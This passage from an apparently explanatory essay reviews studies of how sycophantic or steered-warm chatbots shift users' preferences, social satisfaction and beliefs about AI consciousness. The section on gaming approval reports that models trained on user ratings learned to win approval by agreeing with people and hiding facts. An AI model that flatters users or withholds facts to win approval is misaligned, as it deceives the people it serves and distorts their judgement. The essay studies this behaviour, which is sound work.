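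Their tastes may not have changed. After talking to the AI, people found it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, so some may have corrected a mistaken belief about it. Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people, in which daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. That makes a good first impression a less likely explanation, although people could have spent the month learning what ChatGPT was good at.

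Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems. Participants generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. However, the researchers asked each person about the chatbot they had been using, so this difference could appear even if nobody's tastes changed, since people might already prefer a flattering chatbot to a neutral one.

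Their result on social life is better evidence of a change, because it concerns something other than the chatbot. People who had used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They spent about as much time with others as before, and the researchers found no effect on their intellectual humility or how they rated themselves against the average person. The drop was small and came from an exploratory measure, so it needs to be replicated. It suggests that a flattering system can lower people's approval of their friends even if the friends are no worse than before.

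### When people want something more but like it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a chatbot tries to befriend its users. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

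In the first conversation, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm chatbots and grown fonder of the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings showed no such pattern. Developers who trained on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later.

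Although liking for the warm versions declined, people who used them became nearly 6 points more interested in future AI companionship than people who used the cold ones. Sadness at the end of conversations also rose over the month, and rose faster with the warm versions. Much of that rise came in the last week, so it may partly reflect participants' approaching loss of daily access as the study ended.

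Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern.

If this pattern holds in ordinary use, falling ratings could lead a learner to make the chatbot colder, while more frequent visits could lead it to keep the chatbot warm. Someone who keeps returning to a chatbot she likes less and less may not value it in Lewis's sense, so her visits would be poor evidence of value even though nobody has deceived her.

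The warm versions also made people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. This change in belief could alter what people think they owe these systems, and so what they approve of doing to them.

### Gaming approval and changing values

In simulations, training on users' ratings has taught models to win approval by agreeing with people and by hiding facts. Experiments show that real people often prefer agreement even when it leads them to worse judgements, and OpenAI's account suggests that such preferences influenced a widely used product. The remedies tested so far reduced some of this behaviour, but none removed it reliably.

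Nobody has yet shown that training on approval leads a system to change people's values in a lasting way so that they become easier to please. Williams and colleagues retrained a model on its users' reactions, but those users were simulated. Shi, Ibrahim, Kirk and colleagues studied real people, but the chatbots weren't learning from the participants' ratings. OpenAI did train on real users' ratings, but didn't report measuring what those users valued before and afterwards.

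There is also little evidence about how long any change lasts. In the studies that ran for several weeks, the researchers took their final measurements when the conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues did follow a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation. A month later, the chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship or their beliefs about AI consciousness. One short conversation therefore seems to have had little lasting effect, but many people now talk to the same assistant every day for years.
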